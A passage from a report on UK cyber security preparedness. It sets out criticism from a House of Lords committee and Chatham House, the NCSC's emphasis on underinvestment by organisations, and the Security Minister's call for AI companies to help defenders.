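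Kelly also reported that a House of Lords committee had criticised the government's preparations. This was probably the National Resilience Committee, whose *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records that it took evidence in April from a deputy director of the Government Cyber Unit and an executive from the consultancy Accenture. A year earlier, Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) had argued that cyber security was too low on the political agenda despite repeated warnings. The think tank urged Parliament to pass the bill without further delay and called for more money for the NCSC and law enforcement and more help for small businesses.

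The critics and the NCSC largely agree that the UK is badly exposed, but they emphasise different causes. In its November warning, the NCSC focused on organisations that had spent too little on their technology, while the Lords committee and Chatham House held the government more responsible. Neither criticism assesses Ellison's own performance. He leads the NCSC's resilience work, but ministers decide how much public money to spend and companies decide whether to replace old systems.

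The government does not appear to have replied publicly to the November criticism. The closest thing to an answer came seven months earlier, at the conference where Ellison chaired his panel. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, called on AI companies to work with the government in a "generational endeavour". That could help defenders find and fix weaknesses sooner, but operators would still have to pay for the repairs.
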